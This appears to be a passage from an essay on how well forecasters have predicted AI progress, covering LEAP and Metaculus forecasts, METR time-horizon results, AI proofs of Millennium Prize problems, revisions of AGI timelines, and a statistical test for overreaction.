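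The error on revenue was larger. Part of it came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' combined revenue rate was already about $6.4 billion. Even from that starting point, the tripling that the more optimistic respondents expected would have brought revenue to only $19 billion. Revenue grew almost fivefold, while public concern about AI hardly grew at all, so the survey doesn't fit the idea that forecasters always overestimate real-world effects.

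The respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its ratings of the danger from its own models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, so the medians have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to show much about accuracy, but the respondents' explanations show what went wrong with the weapons forecast. A model could meet the standard either by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat or by giving beginners meaningful help in creating a weapon. Many respondents doubted the first, apparently correctly, but they were wrong not to expect the second.

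People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well at forecasting a year ahead as people who expected it later. Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project all had early dates, and they came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. They chose to publish their names, however, and colleagues with worse results may have chosen to stay anonymous.

### Time horizons in 2026

In its spring 2026 survey, the LEAP panel forecast the longest task, on METR's measure, that any AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster forecast was 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. According to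 the Forecasting Research Institute, this was already within range of both medians, more than seven months before the end of the year.

The panel's error was partly a failure to notice how old its starting figure was. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos since 24 February, so the better system existed before the panel answered. A forecaster who extends a trend from the last published measurement may be starting from a figure that is months out of date.

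Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that her 2025 forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. Her median forecast in January 2026 was that the longest 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, she called this forecast "much too conservative" and guessed that the year-end figure would pass 100 hours.

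METR's November results put the best models' time horizon at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, her January median was too low, but the result was at the edge of her range, and her revised guess has so far been further off. The comparison is rough because METR's new tasks are longer and more open-ended than the ones she had in mind, but it suggests that she revised her forecast too much after one fast month.

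### Two Millennium Prize problems

On 8 September 2026 an internal OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. It was the first Millennium Prize problem that AI solved. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November.

The median LEAP expert gave such a solution a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The question's resolution rules make these forecasts harder to score, though they may now seem far too low. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, has accepted it. The institute's rules require a wait of at least two years, and it took seven to award its only prize so far. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute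 says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the institute also wants mathematicians to understand the Riemann proof, because checking by computer doesn't meet its rules.

The answer for 2027 will therefore be "no", despite two proofs in 2026. Mayland expected this and gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. If the institute accepts either proof by the end of 2030, his forecast for that year will have a Brier score of 0.36 and the median expert's will have 0.64. If it takes seven years again, the median expert will score better, with 0.04 to his 0.16. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so which forecast scores better will depend on how fast the institute works.

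The panel's forecasts imply that it expected a proof in about 2035, nine years too late. A straight line between its 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040 reaches 50% in 2037, and subtracting two years for the institute's rules gives about 2035. Other forecasters gave similar dates. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035 in mid-2026, though only 17 people had answered and the question required AI to work independently. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Yudkowsky's remark that a week before the proof, forecasters still gave 2035 as the date for the Riemann hypothesis.

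AI researchers' forecasts had been even later. In 2016 their median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066, with a 10% chance by 2026. By 2022 their median had moved to 2037. In January 2026 Cotra listed five things that AI probably wouldn't do that year, including writing a paper of that standard from scratch. She expected to be wrong about one of the five, and she seems to have been wrong about the paper.

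People inside the companies were surprised too. OpenAI had set its model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems at once, and The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown as saying, "We didn't expect it to solve any." The model tried the Riemann hypothesis in that run and didn't prove it. A critic who cited that failure in September as a limit on what AI can do in mathematics would have been wrong within eleven weeks.

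The two proofs are strong evidence that forecasters underestimated AI at mathematics, but weaker evidence about jobs where nobody can check the work as exactly.

### How *AI 2027* has held up

*AI 2027* described month by month how AI might develop, so its authors can compare it with events. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on the measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as predicted. In August the project raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%.

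Some of the increase may come from a change in which predictions the AI Futures Project graded. By August it had dropped its older ones, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. One of these had been well behind schedule, since the best model scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, compared with 85% in the scenario. The average also depends on how the project combines the numbers. In the February grading, counting each prediction equally gave 75%, because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule.

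OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. The speed-up of AI research was well behind the prediction, mainly because the authors now think it started lower than they had assumed. Progress on time horizons was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of their model, but only 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error.

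The AI 2027 forecasters call public concern about AI their biggest miss. They also expected China to merge its main AI projects by mid-2026, but saw no sign that it had. But their title for the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", described that period well.

Kokotajlo uses the grading to make a forecast. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, he calculates that an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This is reasonable as long as the rest of the scenario is like the part he has graded. But the later dates in *AI 2027* depend on AI greatly accelerating its own development, and most of the graded predictions cover the period before that happens. A scenario in which progress stalled in 2027 could have received nearly the same grades so far.

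### Critics and optimists

Optimists' predictions of when AI would reach a given milestone have often been wrong. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked such claims in a 1965 report and wrote that no program could yet play even amateur chess, but a program beat him two years later. Chess was a poor example, but Dreyfus was right that the field's methods would soon run into trouble.

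Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave him credit for this in a 2014 study of famous AI predictions. They also concluded that experts' dates for human-level AI had generally been unreliable and overconfident. Armstrong and Sotala had earlier analysed 95 such dates and found that more than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, whatever year it was made. Alexander suspects that the researchers of 2022 had the same habit.

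Company leaders have a mixed record. Musk wrongly guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Amodei's prediction about AI writing 90% of code was also wrong, unless it applied only to companies like his own. In January 2025, Hassabis said that Google DeepMind was close to solving a Millennium Prize problem and might do so within "a year or year and a half". Google DeepMind had not solved it by July 2026, when that period ended, but OpenAI solved the same problem two months later. In June 2025, the president of the Clay institute had said that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Hassabis had a product to promote, but his forecast was much closer than the Clay president's. Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that Hassabis's statement was the biggest influence on his 40% forecast for 2030.

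"Very far away" is hard to score because it has no date, and the same is true of many of the critics' claims. Marcus has done better than most by offering bets. In 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2029, but Musk didn't accept. In December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000. These odds favor Marcus if there is more than a 9% chance that AI falls short, so Brundage has to be at least 91% sure that it will succeed. A win for Marcus would therefore be better evidence that Brundage was overconfident than that Marcus had judged the pace of AI well.

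Lists of hits and misses have a similar weakness. The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Since the predictions don't come with probabilities, a 48% hit rate could be excellent if they were bold or poor if they were safe. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It counts three major predictions as on track, one as wrong (that freely available models would fade) and four as open or too early to grade. The most important prediction, AGI by 2027, still has a year to run.

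### From short-range scores to AGI dates

The people who forecast benchmarks best in the 2022 tournament didn't agree about the more distant future. The correlation between accuracy on the first 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risks, including the risk from AI, was close to zero. Those beliefs were about catastrophe, not dates, but the 2025 survey found much the same when it compared people who expected human-level AI early with those who expected it late.

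Forecasters can agree about what scores models will get on benchmarks but disagree about what those scores mean. Epoch AI points out that this disagreement is a crucial difference between Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Erdil, who thinks it is decades away. If both predict a score of 80% and a model gets 80%, the result favors neither view (the likelihood ratio is 1), however hard the benchmark was. Only questions on which their predictions differ, such as how much work companies will hand over to AI, can show who is right.

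For the same reason, an error in forecasting benchmarks doesn't imply an equally large error in forecasting AGI. The LEAP panel expected time horizons to double about every seven months in 2026, and METR's November results suggest they doubled about twice as fast. The panel's median date for AGI, assuming AGI comes this century, is 24 years away. If everything in those 24 years went twice as fast as the panel expects, AGI would arrive in 2038. If only a third of the wait depends on the abilities METR measures, and only that third went twice as fast, AGI would arrive in 2046. The panel's record on time horizons is a good reason to move its AGI date earlier, but it doesn't show how much earlier.

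The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he has, the likelihood ratio will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by 99 to 91, which is hardly any evidence.

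## Whether forecasters overreacted in 2025 and 2026

The Metaculus forecast for general AI that 80,000 Hours quotes had a median of July 2031 at the start of 2025 and November 2033 a year later. By early December 2026, the median was April 2030. Forecasters added more than two years and then took off more than three and a half. This looks like overreaction, since AI didn't get worse in 2025, but forecasts can also change because someone corrects a model or adopts a different definition. The reasons for a change therefore matter as much as its size.

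| Forecast | Before | After | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2031 (early 2025) | November 2033 (January 2026) | Not recorded |
| Greenblatt, AI research automated by the start of 2029 | 25% (January 2025) | 15% (August 2025) | New evidence |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | 2028 (April 2025) | December 2030 (January 2026) | New evidence and arguments |
| Lifland, AGI | 2031 (April 2025) | January 2035 (January 2026) | Changed model |
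| Greenblatt, same event | 15% | About 26% (March 2026) | New evidence |
| Kokotajlo, Automated Coder | Late 2029 (January 2026) | Mid 2028 (April 2026) | New evidence and a lower bar |
| Lifland, Automated Coder | Early 2032 (January 2026) | Mid 2030 (April 2026) | New evidence |
| Kokotajlo, Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) | New evidence |
| Metaculus, general AI | November 2033 (January 2026) | April 2030 (December 2026) | Not recorded |

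### Later dates in 2025

Metaculus doesn't record why its median moves, but 80,000 Hours tentatively suggests several reasons. Some were new findings, such as that training on mathematics and code hadn't made models good at everyday work. Others were old worries that "became more salient" in the second half of the year, such as that models don't learn on the job. A forecaster who had already accounted for that weakness, and moved her dates again because others were discussing it, would have counted it twice. Meanwhile, progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index had been twice as fast since April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 was in line with the faster trend.

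Greenblatt explained his revision in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). He had thought that AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by that August, but GPT-5 reached only a little over two. He moved his dates later even though the horizon had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024, because he had given a good chance to an even bigger acceleration. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, partly because another year on trend made him more confident that the trend would last.

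A Redwood Research reader asked Greenblatt whether he was reading too much into the release of GPT-5, since OpenAI might have wanted a cheap model more than an impressive one. Greenblatt replied that most of the change in his forecast came from the year as a whole, and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write about it.

He expected the horizon to double every 170 days and gave only about a 25% chance to a faster path that required doublings every 96 days. METR's November 2026 results put the doubling time at 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is much closer to the faster path. In hindsight he changed his forecast in the wrong direction, but that doesn't show that he misread the evidence he had in August 2025.

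The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives dated reasons for the changes in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AGI, meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025 because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic convinced him, though he suspected a slowdown in pretraining had made him receptive to it. In August he moved it to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, and by November he thought events were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*.

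Lifland changed his date mostly because his models changed. In July 2025 he responded to corrections to the old model and to evidence that AI could slow programmers down. In November he responded to early results from a replacement model, which *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) introduced. According to 80,000 Hours, the old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding further improvements, and adding it moved the forecasters' dates one to two years later. The argument that improvements get harder to find was already familiar, and a critic who had said in early 2025 that the forecasters hadn't allowed for this would have been right.

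Newspapers made the change look larger than it was. Several compared a median from the new model with 2027, which was the most likely year as of *AI 2027*'s publication. Some mistook Lifland's settings on the model's website for Kokotajlo's opinion. Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when the scenario was published.

### Earlier dates in 2026

80,000 Hours recorded its explanation of the pessimism on 29 January 2026. In early February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day, and within weeks of the recording 80,000 Hours had to add an update about the new optimism. It thought that the swing toward calm in 2025 had probably been excessive, and that the swing back probably was too. It also raised the possibility that models had become useful enough for ordinary workplaces to adopt, which could feel like faster progress even if the technology was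 still improving at the same rate.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks 15 forecasts, most of them by named researchers. Only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had judged independently, because they were watching the same releases and some had persuaded each other. The essay's author felt he knew which way he would move next and wondered whether he should already have moved. He should have if he expected the average change to be in that direction. But a good forecaster can often guess the most likely direction, since a less likely change the other way may be large enough to balance it.

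In April the AI Futures Project gave several reasons for moving its dates for an Automated Coder earlier. METR had revised its time horizon measurements, new models had stayed on the fast trend, and both forecasters now thought the horizon was doubling faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he required for an Automated Coder, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

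Going from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, the record that spring, to Kokotajlo's old requirement of three years of work (about 6,000 hours) takes 12 doublings. If growth is steady, the faster doubling time brings the milestone forward by 18 months, and lowering the requirement to one year of work brings it forward by about six more. The full model doesn't assume steady growth and its forecast moved less, but on this simple estimate about a quarter of the change came from Kokotajlo's judgement about what the milestone requires.

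Greenblatt reversed his 2025 revision in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). When Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 beat his expectations, he revised his forecast only a little, since some models are bound to be bigger jumps than others. He revised it more when the next models beat his expectations too. He had also seen AI complete programming projects that would take people months, as long as the results were easy to check. He had expected the time horizon on such tasks to be about four times that on METR's tasks, but it now seemed to be about 20 times.

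He was careful not to count the same evidence of progress twice. More useful AI should speed up AI research, but he noted that his forecast already assumed this would happen as full automation came closer. He also listed opposing evidence, mainly that models' judgement was poor and improving more slowly than their other skills.

Greenblatt raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from around 15% to "a bit below 30%", perhaps 26% according to a footnote in the Redwood Research essay. In the same footnote, he gives 30% for an easier milestone, the point when a company would do better to fire its human AI researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020.

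The August update by Lifland and colleagues added new methods but changed the dates little. The next big change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. They expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and now gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

It is harder to say whether that was an overreaction. In Kokotajlo's August model, a speed-up as large as the one the forecasters derived from METR's report had less than a 4% chance. METR wouldn't have been surprised if total progress were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times its historical rate. METR also warned that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted "had multiple plausible interpretations". Suppose METR would publish a finding like this 60% of the time if the speed-up were that large and 10% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio would then be 6, which would raise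 a 4% probability only to 20%.

One of the forecasters' methods instead kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimates, which comes close to treating the speed-up as established. In their defence, such a surprising result also suggests that the August model was wrong, which would make its 4% a poor starting point. Several simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

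Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default, but he thinks many of them were correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If he is right, some of the sudden change in November was a late response to older evidence. Mowshowitz also reports that Patel, who had lengthened his timelines in 2025 because of his work with language models, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

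### A test for too much movement

Augenblick and Rabin's test can detect overreaction even when nobody knows what the right forecast was. It compares movement, the sum of the squared changes in a probability, with the fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Let *p* be today's probability and *q* the probability after the next piece of news. For a rational forecaster the average of *q* is *p*, so

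expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

The two are equal. Someone whose probabilities keep moving should, on average, be getting closer to an answer.

Suppose a forecaster gives transformative AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2036. She drops to 25% after a disappointing year and rises to 45% after a good one.

| Change | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
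|---|---|---|
| 40% to 25% | 0.0225 | 0.0525 |
| 25% to 45% | 0.0400 | −0.0600 |
| Total | 0.0625 | −0.0075 |

Her total movement was 0.0625, but she ended up slightly more uncertain than when she began. The first change doesn't look excessive, because moving away from 50% reduces uncertainty. The apparent overreaction comes from the second change, which took her back toward 50%.

A single path like this does not prove that a forecaster overreacted. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who will see two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will be heads. If the first is heads and the second is tails, her probability goes from 25% to 50% to zero. Her movement is 5/16, which exceeds her initial uncertainty of 3/16 even though she made no mistake. The other possible sequences involve less movement on average, and the average over all four is exactly 3/16.

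Rejecting rationality with 95% confidence from a single path that starts at 50% requires total movement above about 2, which would take more than fifty swings of 20 points each. For a collection of paths, the recommended minimum for using the standard test is a total movement of 3, which would take 48 paths like the one in the table. The same excess across many such paths on unrelated questions would be good evidence of overreaction.

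Greenblatt's published probabilities for the start of 2029 refer to the same milestone and went from 25% to 15% to 26%. The movement is 0.022, and uncertainty rises by 0.005, so the excess is 0.027. Using his 30% for an easier milestone as the last figure would roughly double the excess, to 0.055, only because the definition changed. His two revisions nearly cancelled out, with implied likelihood ratios of 0.53 and 2.

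Adding other forecasters' paths for the same two years wouldn't help much, because they were all reacting to the same news. Unstable guesses can also look like overreaction. Greenblatt says his estimates changed moderately in a week just from thinking about them more. If a forecaster's real view is always 30%, but she writes 27% or 33% at random each month, her answers over two years will have an expected movement of 0.043 even without any news.

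### Weak and strong signals

The experiments by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler suggest which kinds of AI news people are likely to misjudge. They tested 16 strengths of evidence, some much weaker than earlier researchers had used. None of the 21 earlier papers they cite had tested a signal that was right less than 60% of the time, which helps explain why psychologists had concluded that people usually react too little.

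Augenblick and colleagues fitted a formula to the results. If the strength of evidence is the size of the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio,

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Applied to the three illustrative ratios for reasoning failures, with a starting forecast of 40%, it gives:

| News | Likelihood ratio | Correct forecast | Predicted reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| An isolated slip | 0.95 | 39% | 38% |
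| A failure that lasted longer than expected | 0.5 | 25% | 26% |
| Strong evidence of a ceiling | 0.1 | 6% | 11% |

Overreacting to a single slip makes the forecast only one percentage point too low, but the errors add up. After twenty independent slips the forecast should be 19%, while a forecaster who overreacted to each would be at 10%. If all twenty slips came from one weakness, even 19% would be too low.

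Most single model releases and failure papers are probably weak signals. Greenblatt's ratio of 0.53 summed up most of a year. It is about as strong as evidence that is right 65% of the time, which is close to the strength at which people in the experiments reacted correctly. GPT-5 alone should have counted for less. Apple's puzzle paper could reasonably have had a ratio of about 0.5 when it came out, but a typical paper that documents one more kind of mistake has a ratio much closer to 1, so people are more likely to overreact to it than to ignore it.

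A run of releases that all beat expectations can be a strong signal, and so can a result that a forecaster's model considered nearly impossible. Forecasters risk reacting too little to signals like these. In another part of the experiment, participants who saw several signals gave too little weight to their number. When Augenblick and colleagues let participants buy signals, the participants bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. People who follow AI news every day may do something similar.

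In the experiments, people knew exactly how reliable each signal was, but nobody knows how reliable a signal a new AI model is. The evidence from betting and options markets is more realistic, but those markets settle within hours or months. We can still only guess whether people overreact more or less to news about an event that may be decades away.

### Forecasters who changed little

LEAP's forecasts were steadier than those of the well-known forecasters. In summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, LEAP asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters'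 from 7.50 to 7.89.

Some participants changed their answers by more than the averages suggest. While 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. The same nine months of news made some people much more impressed by AI and others much less, which is hard to explain if everyone was simply following the public mood.

This is still limited evidence against overreaction. Two surveys can't show whether the panel became more pessimistic in autumn 2025 and then recovered, and the second took place six months before METR's report on Anthropic. A forecaster could also move their date for AGI from 2033 to 2030 without changing their view of its impact by 2040.

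*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* looked for momentum in about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If forecasters were slow to react, a rise one day would tend to be followed by another the next. Overall, forecasts that had risen tended to fall back instead, probably because of noise on questions with few forecasters. The busiest questions had slight momentum from one day to the next (a correlation of perhaps 0.1), but it was gone by the second day.

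These results count against the idea that Metaculus forecasters are generally slow to react to news. They are little evidence about swings that last for months, such as those in the AGI forecast, because a crowd could react to each day's news without delay and still become too pessimistic over a year.

### Why median dates can't be tested directly

The movement test doesn't work on the medians in the news, because a rational forecaster's median doesn't have to equal the average of her future medians. Suppose she gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives in 2030 and a 40% chance that it arrives in 2060, and she'll find out next year which is right. Her median today is 2030. Next year there is a 40% chance that it will move to 2060, and otherwise it will stay at 2030, so she should expect it to be 12 years later on average, even though she has made no mistake.

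Average dates do obey the rule, but they have no fixed scale. A three-year change is large for someone who is sure that AGI will come within five years and small for someone whose range covers a century. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if nothing else is known about a forecaster's uncertainty, any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a rational forecaster. Testing such a series also requires knowing how the variance of the forecast changed.

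Uncertainty about timelines can grow for good reasons. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether a year of new data should make its forecast of an Automated Coder less uncertain. The project replied that it should on average, "or else we're messing something up". But it said uncertainty could easily rise if the dates moved later, because the probability would then spread over more years.

A shift in the median can also make a modest change in probability look dramatic. In January 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 50% chance of general AI by November 2033. A later Metaculus forecast gave a 50% chance by November 2030 and a 75% chance by October 2036. Linear interpolation between those two points gives about a 63% chance by November 2033. The median had shifted earlier by three years, but the probability of general AI by November 2033 had risen by only about 13 percentage points.

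The test needs repeated probability forecasts for the same event by the same date. Researchers could take these from Metaculus's past curves for general AI, using dates well away from the median because a change from exactly 50% can't show excess movement. LEAP's impact question would also work, since panellists gave a probability for each level and researchers can add up the movement across levels.

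Neither would provide many independent paths. The 56 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI that Alexander counted on Metaculus would be a better start, since they cover different subjects and have known answers. If each had opened at 20%, rational forecasters would have produced a total movement of about 9 by the time all the questions resolved, which is three times the minimum that Augenblick and Rabin recommend.
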